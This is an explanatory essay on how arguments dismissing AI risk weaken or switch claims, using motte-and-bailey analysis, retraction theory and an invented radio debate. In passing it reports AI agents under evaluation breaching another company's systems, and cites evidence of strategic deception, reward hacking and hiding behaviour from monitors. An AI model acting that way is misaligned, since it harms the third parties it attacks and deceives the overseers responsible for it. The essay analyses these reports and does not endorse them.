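# How claims shift and weaken in public arguments that dismiss AI risk

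## What is being claimed when AI risk is dismissed

In public debate, AI risk usually means the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about machines escaping human control, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the worry to more readers in 2014. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The argument intensified again in September 2026, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, when Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the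 chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

A *dismissal* of AI risk is an argument that the risk deserves little or no special attention. People who dismiss the risk in public often make different claims at different times. They may say one day that dangerous AI is impossible, and another day that it is a long way off, that engineers could control it, or that climate change matters more. These claims differ in how much they assert and in what follows from them, so it matters which one a speaker is defending at a given moment.

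### The argument in four steps

The usual argument for AI risk runs like this:

1. Developers build very capable AI systems.
2. Some of those systems pursue harmful ends, or people use them for harmful ends.
3. People fail to control the systems, or to stop the misuse.
4. The harm is catastrophic.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, is the nearest thing to an official account of AI risk. It defines "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain, and names three conditions for it. The systems need sufficient capabilities, such as hiding their behaviour from monitors and carrying out long plans unaided. They also need a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, either because somebody directs them to or because they are "misaligned",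 meaning they tend to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. Finally, people have to deploy them where they have access and opportunity.

Those conditions roughly match the first three steps. The severity of harm also depends on where a system is deployed, since one with permissions on an energy grid can do more damage than a customer-service chatbot. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find extinction plausible and others do not. They discuss malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under a separate heading. In the four-step version, malicious use enters at step 2 and does not require a machine with its own aims.

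They judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a newer statement from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The incident makes it hard to maintain that these three conditions could never occur together. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because people stopped it. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it also declines to treat uncertainty about that outcome as evidence that AI agents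 will stay controllable.

### Where a dismissal can break the argument

The conclusion depends on all four steps, so refuting any one of them defeats this argument for it. Surveys of sceptical arguments divide the objections into more categories, but these four steps are enough to show how much two dismissals can differ.

The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes claims about AI's capability. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes him as objecting that people who warn of doom treat intelligence as a single quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals through humans to an omniscient machine. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he needs no theory of intelligence, because later GPT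 models are plainly more intelligent than earlier ones and at some point the series will pass human level. They disagree about whether progress on the tasks tested so far carries over to the abilities that would make a system dangerous, and a general definition of intelligence will not settle that.

Other critics do not dispute how capable AI could become, but deny that it would pursue harmful ends. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues responding to the 2023 statement, points out that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and cables. It argues that a superintelligent system would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity. This argument does not apply to misuse, which the essay accepts as a real danger.

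Richards and colleagues deny the control step in the same essay. A system could do without people only if mining, chip-making and power supply were fully automated, and they see each stage on the way there as a "checkpoint" at which humans could intervene. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite rely instead on monitoring, which they expect to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

On severity, Richards and colleagues argue that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and that none of these applies to current AI. They also grant that flawed AI systems could be implicated in millions of deaths. They have therefore denied step 4 if "catastrophic" means extinction, but conceded it if millions of deaths are enough.

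A person can also deny that the risk deserves *priority* without disputing any step of the argument for it. The 2023 statement was itself a claim about priorities. Richards and colleagues respond that governments, funders and researchers have limited money and attention. They offer asteroids as a comparison, since a large strike is a known danger to the species, yet societies spend little on preventing one. This kind of argument has to compare problems, including roughly what another hour or dollar would achieve on each. Arguing that other problems deserve priority does not show that the danger is unreal or that AI is safe.

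One recent objection doesn't fit on this list. The essay in Prospect argues that the real counter-argument concerns the framing of the debate rather than the probabilities. It says the AI industry has set the terms, and that journalists trust industry insiders too readily while ignoring the critics. If that is right, it changes how much weight an insider's estimate, such as Hubinger's 10 per cent, should carry as evidence for the four steps, but it doesn't make any of them false.

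### Dismissal and scepticism

*Scepticism* about AI risk is only the view that the risk has a low or uncertain probability. To dismiss the risk, a speaker must also assume something about what deserves attention, and can easily leave that assumption unstated.

Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", which by itself would make them sceptics. Their essay is a dismissal because it also concludes that existential risk from superintelligent AI should not be a global priority. The dismissal is mild, since they do not want research on the subject to stop and think some of it is worthwhile.

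The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is closer to a plain sceptic, though his case is borderline. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) tells readers that they need not worry about Coxon's suggestion that humanity might be gone in five years. He calls end-of-the-world scenarios absurd fantasies and thinks the constant focus on them has made things worse, but he also writes that AI is already causing harm and that there are many real risks. This amounts to a dismissal of extinction by 2030 but not of AI risk in general, so the two labels only make sense when the risk is specified.

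Scepticism can also be plain uncertainty. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of existing evaluations, finds emerging support for strategic deception and for "reward hacking" (scoring well through a loophole without doing the intended task), while the evidence on situational awareness remains highly contested. Its overall rating is weak plausibility, which it attributes to the immaturity of the tests, and it explicitly declines to conclude that the risk is low. Anyone who cites the rating as a reason to ignore the risk is making an inference that the review ruled out.

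A low probability must sometimes justify dismissing a risk, or nobody could ignore anything. Richards and colleagues compare some arguments for AI risk to Pascal's wager, because if extinction counts as an infinite cost, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else and ends the debate. They are right to distrust that reasoning. But their objection applies to infinite costs, not to an argument that multiplies a very large finite cost by 10 or even 1 per cent.

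### Stronger and weaker claims

Claim A is *stronger* than claim B if A entails B (A cannot be true while B is false) and B does not entail A. For example, "AI will never be able to threaten humanity" is stronger than "AI will not be able to threaten humanity before 2050". The first entails the second, but someone who accepts the second can still believe that AI will be able to threaten humanity in 2060.

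Every situation in which A is true is also one in which B is true, and therefore

P(A) ≤ P(B).

"Not before 2050" is a weaker claim than "never", so it is easier to defend. Any evidence that refutes it also refutes "never", but evidence against "never" may not refute it. The weaker claim also supports less. "Never" would be an excellent reason to do nothing about the danger, but "not before 2050" is not enough, because preparing might take thirty years.

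Moving from a claim to one that it entails is a *weakening*. If neither claim entails the other, as with "dangerous AI is not coming soon" and "people could control dangerous AI", the move is a *switch*. A speaker who switches has made a new claim that needs its own evidence, even though the switch may sound like a softening. For example, forecasts about when dangerous AI will arrive are not evidence that people could control it.

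When one claim is stronger than another, its denial is weaker. Extinction is one kind of catastrophe, so a forecast of extinction is stronger than a forecast of catastrophe, but "there will be no extinction" is weaker than "there will be no catastrophe". The title of Marcus's article is a very weak denial. It is compatible with extinction in 2035, and with a disaster in 2028 that leaves survivors. This weakness is not a fault, because a weak denial is enough to contradict a forecast as strong as extinction by 2030.

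### Commitment

Before we can say that someone has weakened a claim, we have to establish that the claim was theirs. A *commitment* is a statement that others in a discussion can fairly hold a speaker to because of what the speaker has said. It may differ from what the speaker privately believes. People who change their minds without telling anyone still have the old commitment. They give it up by *retraction*, which means making clear that they no longer stand by it.

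Speakers are committed to the obvious consequences of what they say, as well as to the statement itself. Someone who says "never" is also committed to "not before 2050". How far this extends is open to argument, but consequences that take a page of reasoning to find probably should not count. Suppositions do not count. Richards and colleagues suppose "for the sake of argument" that superintelligence will emerge, which does not commit them to predicting it. They are committed to the claim that extinction by a superintelligent rogue AI is "not an impossibility", because they assert it in their own voice. Their essay's title calls the risk an illusion, which is a stronger claim than "extremely unlikely", but magazine editors often write the headlines, so it would be rash to hold them to a word that may not be theirs.

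### Motte-and-bailey doctrines

The best-known account of how a weaker claim can protect a stronger one comes from *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel, 2005), a polemic against postmodernism. It uses the analogy of a medieval castle with a *motte* and a *bailey*. The bailey is pleasant land behind a ditch, where people want to live but which they cannot hold against a serious attack. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, which is dark and dank but easy to defend. The inhabitants retreat to the tower when attacked and return to the land when the attackers give up. A *motte-and-bailey doctrine* has a core of dull but defensible claims, surrounded by exciting ones that its proponents want but can only lightly defend.

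One of Shackel's main examples is Michel Foucault on truth. Foucault writes that truth "is already power", which is startling if "truth" has its usual meaning. But he also stipulates that by "truth" he means a system of ordered procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel substitutes that definition for the word throughout the passage, which leaves only some ordinary remarks about institutions, and these are the motte. Shackel considers the reply that Foucault was offering a real theory of truth, and argues that such a theory would be false because any belief that a society manufactures would then be true, including the belief that the sun goes round the earth.

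In a 2014 post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Shackel explained that a motte-and-bailey doctrine is neither a fallacy nor an equivocation, though examples like this had led many readers to think it was one or the other. A fallacy is an invalid argument, whereas a doctrine is a body of propositions. Equivocation gives one term different meanings where its meaning should stay fixed, but moving from a doctrine's bold propositions to its safe ones does not generally require any word to change its meaning. Because a doctrine is a body of propositions, he adds, those propositions may come from different people. The doctrine does, however, provide an opportunity for fallacies. The basic one is to offer arguments for the motte as if they were arguments for the bailey, and its crudest form is "Motte, therefore Bailey".

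In an invented example, a columnist writes that AI could never threaten humanity and that governments should ignore the whole subject. When a critic objects, she answers that today's chatbots cannot wipe anybody out. She has not changed the meaning of any word, and her answer may well be true. But she commits a fallacy if she then uses it to argue that governments should ignore the subject. Bengio and colleagues accepted, on the evidence up to December 2025, that today's systems cannot do this, and still wrote that managing loss of control could require substantial preparation in advance. Their position is consistent, so the premise does not entail the conclusion.

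The columnist's answer was a weakening, because "never" entails "not today". If she had answered that engineers can always turn the machines off, that would have been a switch. Shackel's definition covers both, because it requires only that one claim be attractive and poorly defended and that another be safe. Under it, the attractive claim need not entail the safe one.

Many people know the idea through Scott Alexander's blog post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, which describes somebody making a bold claim, retreating to an obvious one when challenged, and returning to the bold one when the argument is over. Alexander calls this a fallacy, but Shackel does not. Alexander's vocabulary can also be confusing, because he calls the motte the "strong" position, meaning that it is easy to defend, although it asserts less and so is usually the weaker claim by the test of entailment.

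Shackel treats the pattern as dishonest. His 2005 paper is about "dishonest devices", his 2014 post describes deceitful trickery, and his definition includes a motive, since the bailey is what the proponent desires. But a muddled speaker could follow exactly the same pattern as a cynical one, so one can describe it without judging honesty or motive. It is enough to record which claim a speaker makes when nobody objects, which one they defend when somebody does, and whether the reasons given for the safe claim support the bold one.

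Shackel also says that the diagnosis is "invariably fatal" to a doctrine, which seems too hasty for arguments about AI. The diagnosis may discredit a way of defending the doctrine, but a claim with poor defenders can still be true. The columnist's "never" would have to be tested against the evidence, however she responded when a critic pressed her.

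## Recording the claims and ranking them by strength

Whether a speaker has weakened a claim depends on exactly what the claim was, and memory is a poor guide to that. People tend to remember a position ("he thinks it's all hype"), from which nothing definite follows. So the procedure starts with writing the statements down, ideally from a recording or a transcript, with one row for each. A row needs:

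- the date and the speaker's name
- the exact words
- the audience
- the question that the speaker was answering
- the claim, put as one plain sentence
- the conclusion for which the speaker used it

The question matters because it limits the answer. If an interviewer asks whether ChatGPT could wipe out humanity and the guest says "no", the guest has made a claim only about ChatGPT. Even if the same guest said "AI never could" the day before, the claim hasn't weakened, because the second answer was to a narrower question. The audience matters too, because a speaker may leave out qualifications on breakfast television that he would give at a conference. The two rows would then differ only because he had less time.

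People can also use the same claim to support opposite conclusions. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy lists the objection that nobody can make AI safe, so safety research is wasted effort. He also thinks that permanent control of a superintelligent machine is effectively impossible, but he treats this as a reason for alarm. A record that included claims but not the conclusions drawn from them would group him with the skeptics he was arguing against.

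Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, took that view of Yampolskiy's from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break down the podcast guests' statements about AI into conclusions and premises. The models labelled each premise by type (fact, forecast, cause, definition or value) and by whether the guest had stated it. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 76 per cent rested on at least one unstated premise. Anyone who makes a record by hand will also have to supply such premises, and should mark them as unstated, because a critic can easily supply one that the speaker would reject.

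Their method is better for comparing hundreds of speakers than for following one. The models worked from summaries of the transcripts, which can lose the difference between "never" and "not for decades". Two human reviewers found no invented content in 200 of the arguments, but that kind of check is better at catching an invented premise than a missing "probably". Because they were studying disagreement between people, Koçak and colleagues also excluded every pairing of an optimistic and a pessimistic argument from the same person, including 40 on existential risk. Those pairings might be a good place to start studying shifts, although a person can be hopeful about one danger and gloomy about another without having shifted.

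The entry for Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook for years, shows why a row should hold only one claim. In it he concludes that catastrophic risks from AI are "overstated and manageable". These are two claims, and either could be true without the other. If LeCun later defended only one of them, a single row combining both would not show that he had dropped the other.

### Five scales

Once the claims are plain sentences, one can ask in what respect one of them asserts less than another. Five scales cover most cases.

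| Scale | Stronger denial | Weaker denial |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | It cannot happen | It probably will not happen |
| Time | It will never happen | It will not happen for decades |
| Severity of harm | AI will do no serious harm | AI will not cause extinction |
| Range of systems | No AI could do this | Today's chatbots could not do this |
| Action recommended | Governments should do nothing about it | Governments should not put it ahead of present harms |

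Probability, time, severity and range of systems fit into a single formula. Let D(S, h, t) mean that some AI system in the range S does harm of severity h or worse by the date t. Then a denial has the form

P(D(S, h, t)) ≤ p.

The claim gets weaker if p rises, t moves earlier, h becomes more severe, or S shrinks. Each of these changes to t, h or S describes an event that is already part of the original one, and a part cannot be more probable than the whole. Suppose the chance of any AI killing a million people by 2100 is at most 1 per cent. Then the chance of a chatbot causing extinction by 2040 is also at most 1 per cent. A speaker who moves from the first claim to the second has weakened it in three ways, but a listener who attends only to the percentage will not notice.

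A claim can also get weaker on one scale and stronger on another. For example, a speaker might go from "at most a 5 per cent chance of extinction by 2100" to "at most a 0.1 per cent chance by 2030". The earlier date weakens the claim, but the lower percentage strengthens it. Neither statement entails the other, so the move is a switch, and the two scales can't sensibly be combined to rank one statement as stronger overall.

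The range of systems a claim covers is easy to overlook because a speaker can use the word "AI" for all of them. *A Modern Luddite Guidebook to AI Discourse*, a personal blog post about criticisms of AI, suggests asking whether someone means that the current model is garbage or that AI will always be garbage, and the same question can be asked about claims of danger.

Action differs from the other four because it concerns what people ought to do, which can't be derived from any combination of p, t, h and S without a value judgement. Speakers often leave that judgement out. Koçak and colleagues found that 42.5 per cent of the value premises in their collection were implicit, compared with about 5 per cent of the forecasts. The main reason to record the conclusion as well as the claim is that the recommendation may appear only in the conclusion.

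These scales have some precedent. Yampolskiy quotes a definition of sceptics as people who doubt how likely the dangers are, how severe they would be, or whether putting resources into safety research is practical. These doubts match the scales for probability, severity and action. He reserves the label "AI risk deniers" for people who reject any concern, even about systems already in use, which matches the scale for the range of systems.

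### An invented example

In this invented example, a commentator makes five statements in a radio debate on 3 March, while a critic presses him, and a sixth on 10 March in a talk to a friendly business audience.

| | Question or objection | The commentator's words | Claim in one sentence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Could AI ever be a threat? | "Machines will never match people." | No machine will ever be as capable as a human being. | The subject deserves no attention. |
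| 2 | Look how fast it is improving. | "Not for decades." | No machine will be that capable within twenty years. | Nobody needs to act yet. |
| 3 | And after that? | "If they do, they will do as they're told." | Machines that capable will follow instructions. | No special precautions are necessary. |
| 4 | What if they don't? | "If not, we can switch them off." | People could switch off such a machine if it disobeyed. | No special precautions are necessary. |
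| 5 | So you would ignore all this? | "I only say present harms come first." | Present harms deserve attention before future ones. | Money should go to present harms first. |
| 6 | What about machines as clever as we are? | "It's science fiction and nothing to worry about." | No machine will ever be that capable, and nobody needs to worry. | The subject deserves no attention. |

Moving from "never" (1) to "not for decades" (2) weakens the claim about timing, since the first entails the second. In conversation, though, "not for decades" often suggests that the thing will happen eventually, which contradicts "never". The sentence in the table leaves out this suggestion because the commentator has not said it. A critic who wants to attribute it to him should first ask whether he means it.

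The move from "not for decades" (2) to "they will do as they're told" (3) is a switch to a different claim, since neither entails the other. Machines might match people only in 2080 and then disobey, and he would be right about the date but wrong about obedience. They might also match people in 2029 and obey.

The same test works on the move from obedience (3) to the off switch (4). Machines might always obey but run so many hospitals and power grids that nobody could shut them down if they were to disobey. Or a machine might disobey and an engineer might pull the plug. The argument has therefore moved to a different claim again, though "if not" makes the new claim sound like a weaker version of the old one.

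As people normally use "if", "machines will always obey" does not entail "if a machine disobeys, we can switch it off", so moving from the first claim to the second is not a weakening. A driver who says that the handbrake will hold if the main brakes fail is talking about the handbrake, and she can be wrong about it even if the main brakes never fail. Textbook logic would count the move as a weakening, because it treats an "if" sentence as true whenever its first half is false.

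The commentator shifts again between the off switch (4) and "present harms come first" (5), from a claim about machines to a claim about priorities. A working off switch would not show that present harms should get the money first, since governments might have dealt with most of them already. Present harms might also deserve the money first even if no off switch worked, for instance if nobody knew how to build one. The word "only" also implies that he has been saying nothing more than this, but the four rows above show that he had said much more.

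When a speaker switches from one kind of claim to another, different evidence becomes relevant. Koçak and colleagues point out that evidence can gradually settle disagreements about forecasts, that research and critical tests can narrow disagreements about causes, and that disagreements about values call for something more like negotiation. The commentator began with a forecast, moved on to claims about how machines would behave and whether people could stop them, and finished with a value judgement.

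A week later, he returns to a stronger claim (6). In the question, "it" refers to machines as clever as people, and calling these science fiction repeats the claim that they will not exist. He may only have meant that they do not exist yet, since submarines were once science fiction too. But "nothing to worry about" is still a much stronger claim than "present harms come first", so on either reading he has gone back to the conclusion he drew in the first row. This does not settle whether the moves on 3 March were retreats, which depends on whether he had given up the earlier claims and whether he said so.

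### What a list of objections leaves out

Existing surveys of sceptical arguments instead collect objections in order to answer them. Yampolskiy sorts 35 named objections, and a remainder of unnamed ones, into six categories: priorities, technical matters, AI safety research, ethics, bias, and miscellaneous. The ethical objections include the view that humanity should make way for smarter beings. The objections he calls biased include the complaint that safety researchers don't write code.

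Most of the commentator's lines resemble objections in this survey. It classes "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "We can Always just Turn it Off" as technical objections, and puts "Too Far" and "Short Term AI Concerns over AGI Safety" under priorities. "AI risk is science fiction" appears in a further list of objections for later analysis. So "never" and "not for decades" are in different categories although the first entails the second, while "not for decades" and "present harms come first" share a category although they are independent. Sorting objections by subject is useful for finding the standard reply but is little help in ranking them by strength.

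Yampolskiy also quotes a simpler scheme from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who hears three kinds of objection when he explains the problem to technical audiences. Some people deny that there is a problem. Others deflect by accepting that it is real but arguing against trying to solve it, perhaps because something else matters more. The rest offer an instant solution. Russell's scheme fits a live argument better, since the commentator's "never" is a denial and his off switch is an instant solution, but it still doesn't record which came first.

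A longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), sorts objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion" and "'Something' Is Impossible Illusion". This arrangement treats every objection as a mistake, which is the point in dispute, and it groups together claims of very different strength. The section on time includes both the claim that superintelligence is hundreds or thousands of years away and the view of Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, that the future is too uncertain for such concerns to be meaningful. These are different claims, because anyone who thinks the future is that uncertain has no grounds for saying that superintelligence is hundreds of years away.

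In a footnote to the same section, Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, puts the likelihood of things going well by default at 90 per cent, which leaves about a 10 per cent chance that they do not. Evan Hubinger warned of a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade, whereas Shah's figure has no timeframe. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy distinguish denialists, who dismiss the dangers altogether, from sceptics, who doubt their extent. But they discuss both under the same headings, so the distinction doesn't help with a particular entry.

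A list also doesn't preserve the order in which claims were made. If the commentator had begun with "present harms come first" and worked his way up to "never", he would have contributed the same entries. Many entries name no speaker or introduce the view with "some have argued", so a reader cannot tell from the survey alone whether the 35 objections come from one person or from 35. Shorter treatments are also organized by argument rather than by speaker. For example, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) evaluates three arguments common in popular media.

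### Errors in making the record

The most likely error in recording a claim is to paraphrase it as a stronger one. Yampolskiy, for example, groups people under the heading "Superintelligence is Impossible", though he says most of them give superintelligence a very small probability, usually not zero. If a critic records the heading as their claim, anyone in the group who later says "very unlikely" will seem to have backed down, even though that was their view all along.

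Scott Alexander took the economist Daron Acemoglu to be arguing that "AI can't cause future problems because it causes present problems", which would be a very bad argument. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who are themselves critical of AI risk scepticism, remark that the original reads differently and that Alexander may have misinterpreted it. They say this while discussing the view that present harms should take precedence, a much weaker claim that is much easier to defend. Recording the exact words next to the plain restatement lets other people check a paraphrase like Alexander's.

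Sympathetic listeners make the opposite error. They may record "machines will never match people" as "machines are unlikely to match people soon" because they assume the commentator meant that. If he later says "not for decades", the record won't show that he weakened his claim. The recorded sentence should be exactly as strong as his words, even if they were foolish.

Qualifiers get lost easily, especially at the ends of sentences. Dubhashi and Lappin, two academics whom Yampolskiy quotes, judged the probability of a technological singularity (a runaway growth in machine intelligence) to be "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future". Without the last six words, they seem to be talking about all time. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote another writer as saying that computers that can fully mimic the human brain will exist only in Hollywood scripts, "at least for the near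 future". They keep the qualifier but put the quotation under the heading about impossibility, so a reader who skims the headings will think the writer said such computers will never exist.

Each headline should have its own row, attributed to the outlet. In 2017 The Verge ran a headline saying that Google's head of AI, John Giannandrea, thought scare stories about superintelligent AI were stupid. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote him as calling the hype around AI "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible". A person could say that about hype and still think that superintelligence would be dangerous. Unless the article shows Giannandrea calling the stories stupid, the record should attribute that word to The Verge.

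## Telling a retreat from a correction or a concession

If someone says "never" on Monday and "not for decades" on Tuesday, that alone is no reason to think less of them. People should drop claims they find they can't defend, and debate would be pointless if nobody did. Whether the change was a retreat depends on how the speaker made it and what they said afterward.

### When a speaker ought to give way

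In *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, Krabbe (1999) asks which retractions a fair discussion should allow. The paper builds on a 1995 book he wrote with Douglas Walton, another argumentation theorist. Krabbe starts from the simplest kind of dispute, in which one person defends a thesis and the other doubts it without asserting the opposite. They can agree only if the defender gives up the thesis or the doubter gives up the doubt, so every successful discussion ends with a retraction.

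In Krabbe's running example, Peter says that the fine skating weather is holding, Olga asks why, and Peter answers, "Well, maybe not." Krabbe counts this as a successful discussion, although neither of them has offered an argument. Peter doesn't have to explain why he gave up the thesis, because he is simply giving in to Olga. By the same standard, a public figure who says "I was wrong about that" has done enough, and doesn't have to explain to a curious critic how the mistake came about.

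Krabbe has other reasons for allowing retractions. Someone who never takes back a statement, even when faced with a cogent argument against it, is hardly reasonable. And someone whose statements contradict each other has to give up at least one of them once another person points this out. But retractions can also wreck a discussion. In one of his examples, a speaker admits that a certain man is trustworthy, and the other person argues that the speaker must therefore accept the man's statement. The speaker then takes back the admission the argument relied on, saying that perhaps the man isn't trustworthy after all.

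Someone who asserts a claim has to defend it if challenged. Someone who only concedes it lets the other side use it as a premise, but does not have to defend it. If Peter asks Olga whether she would agree that the almanac is right, and she says yes, he cannot then demand her reasons. Krabbe calls that demand a subtle straw man because it treats her concession as an assertion. Similarly, a sceptic who grants that superintelligence might arrive by 2035, just to see what would follow, does not have to defend that date, and she is not retracting a claim if she later calls the date absurd.

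Some reasons depend on each other, so withdrawing one withdraws the others. In a longer version of the conversation, Peter says that according to John the almanac predicts good skating. This argument has three parts: John says that the almanac predicts it, John is right about what the almanac says, and the almanac is right about the weather. When Olga asks what good the almanac is, Peter admits "perhaps not much" and points to some weather reports instead. She then asks whether anyone should trust John, but this no longer matters, because Peter withdrew the whole argument when he gave up the almanac. If he had given reasons to trust the almanac, he would have withdrawn those too. He keeps his thesis, but only the weather reports now support it.

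In a note, Krabbe limits this rule to reasons that work only in combination. If Peter had offered the almanac and the weather reports as two separate arguments, he could have given up one and relied on the other. Someone who says "AI won't be dangerous, because it is far off and because it has no will of its own" has given two separate reasons, and refuting the forecast doesn't refute the point about will. But if they say AI is far off because it needs a new kind of chip and nobody can build one, they need both claims.

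A speaker who retracts a claim can also lose one of his own arguments. In another of Krabbe's dialogues, Wilma cites the almanac as evidence of a good skating season, and Bruce replies that it also forecasts a storm. When she asks why the almanac would be any good, he points out that she has just relied on it, so she has to find other evidence. The same can happen in dismissals of AI risk. Suppose a commentator bases "not for decades" on a survey of experts, and a critic points out that many of those experts also see a real chance of catastrophe. If the commentator answers that such surveys are worthless, he can no longer use the survey to support his timeline.

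Doubters can shift their position too. Olga first accepts that the almanac predicts good skating and attacks only its reliability. After Peter defends its reliability, she says that perhaps the prediction isn't in the almanac. Krabbe would forbid this in a strict discussion but might allow it in a more relaxed one, since Olga had conceded the point freely. Most public debates are relaxed, so condemning either side for a single such move would be harsh.

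### Restating a claim in front of an audience

In real arguments, people seldom withdraw a claim without replacing it. *Strategic maneuvering in response to an accusation of inconsistency*, a chapter of an Amsterdam dissertation on political interviews, suggests why. A politician goes on the programme to account for his words, and if he simply withdraws a claim, he has no account to give. He therefore tends to replace it with a modified version. If his earlier arguments still support the new version, the discussion continues. If he makes a completely new claim, he starts another discussion, which is a practical reason to distinguish switching claims from weakening one.

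The following chapter, *The reasonableness of responses to an accusation of inconsistency*, sets three conditions for doing this fairly:

- *Openness*: the speaker leaves the critic free to go on criticising, and even to make a new accusation of inconsistency.
- *Relevance*: he gives up one of the two inconsistent claims altogether, so that the inconsistency disappears.
- *Clarity*: he words the change clearly enough for others to understand it.

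The accuser also has duties, such as having good grounds for attributing both claims to the speaker. The chapter illustrates the three conditions with interviews by Jon Sopel of the BBC.

In December 2007 Alan Duncan, a Conservative politician, told Sopel that his party wanted approval for nuclear sites and designs, a proper carbon price and no subsidy, so that people could invest. Sopel played a clip from July 2006 in which Duncan had said that nuclear power should be "there as a last resort in many respects". Duncan replied that it was "unhelpful to get hooked on two words" and that the policy had always been the same. According to the chapter, he breached the condition of openness because his remark made Sopel look like a nitpicker to viewers, which discouraged him from pressing the point. Sopel still responded, "So you are fine about nuclear", but this addressed Duncan's present view,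 not the change.

The change looks smaller in a longer extract from the 2006 interview than it does in the clip. Duncan had also said then that there was "bound to be an element of nuclear power generation" in the mix. He had asked for honest costs and a solution for nuclear waste, and perhaps a price for carbon, much as he did in 2007. By 2007 he had dropped only the idea of exploring every alternative first. He said that nothing had changed, which is the opposite of retracting that idea, yet the chapter treats his answer as a retraction. Clips of people talking about AI are likely to mislead in the same way, because the boldest ten seconds of an interview tend to be shared most.

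The chapter illustrates a breach of relevance with an interview of William Hague, then the Conservative foreign affairs spokesman. In November 2006 he opposed the government's identity card scheme, and Sopel reminded him that his party had supported identity cards in December 2004. Hague answered that he and Michael Howard had "supported the principle of those", subject to the details. In this move, called a *dissociation*, the speaker splits one idea into two, then keeps one part and gives up the other. The chapter accepts that a dissociation can be an excellent way to clarify something, but objects that Hague presented the split as if he had made it in 2004. This way, he seemed to have dealt with the inconsistency while shielding the original claim from further criticism.

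I would not be so sure.

The chapter infers from Sopel's accusation that the 2004 support was unqualified, but interviewers can accuse people unfairly. The words Hague and Howard used in December 2004 would settle the matter. Hague was describing his old position accurately if they had made their support conditional on cost and design, but rewriting it if they had backed the cards without conditions. The chapter remarks that his answer was easy to get away with because Sopel didn't have the old record to hand. Without that record, the exchange also can't show that Hague misrepresented his position.

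Yvette Cooper, then the housing minister, did better in July 2007, when Sopel put it to her that she had left decisions up to local councils, so they could decide not to build any houses. She said no, councils would "all have to accept their responsibility to deliver more homes", but they could choose where to put them and what kinds to build. The chapter uses her answer to illustrate clarity, because viewers could tell which decisions belonged to the councils and Sopel was free to ask about any of them. Whether she had changed her position or only explained it depends on how she had put it at the start of the programme. Either way, nobody could fairly quote her afterwards as saying that councils could refuse to build.

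### Weakening a claim without changing the words

A speaker can also keep the wording of a claim that looks specific and exciting, but reinterpret it as something trivial or uninteresting when it runs into trouble. Boudry (2011) calls this a *deflationary revision* in *Here be Dragons*, a thesis on pseudoscience, in a chapter based on work with Johan Braeckman. The Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, predicted the Second Coming of Christ in 1873–74. When nothing visible happened, they argued that Christ had returned as predicted, but as an invisible spirit. Boudry also quotes a scene in Evelyn Waugh's *Brideshead Revisited* where a Jesuit asks Rex Mottram what he would think if the Pope forecast rain and none fell. Rex supposes that it would be raining spiritually, but people would be too sinful to see it.

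A columnist might write that machines will never reason and then, when one proves a new theorem, say that it did not *really* reason. She may have held a demanding theory of reasoning all along, in which case she is only clarifying her original claim. But if no observation could now show that a machine "really" reasons, her claim is no longer a reason to be calm about AI, because a machine that does not "really" reason might be just as dangerous as one that does.

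Boudry distinguishes this from *multiple endpoints*, where the claim is open to several readings from the start. A horoscope can be read specifically or metaphorically, so a believer can count the striking matches as successes and interpret the rest loosely enough to fit. Almost any later version of such a claim will be a fair reading of the original words. It would then be true that the speaker was only clarifying, but only because the original claim was so vague.

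Revising a theory under pressure is normal in science too. Boudry points out that every scientific research programme protects its core claims with auxiliary hypotheses. A revision is a bad sign when it protects the core and achieves nothing else. Other people can check a forecaster's revision if she moves from "never" to "not before 2050" and names the obstacle she expects to last until then, but not if she moves to "not for a long time".

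### Two kinds of logical rudeness

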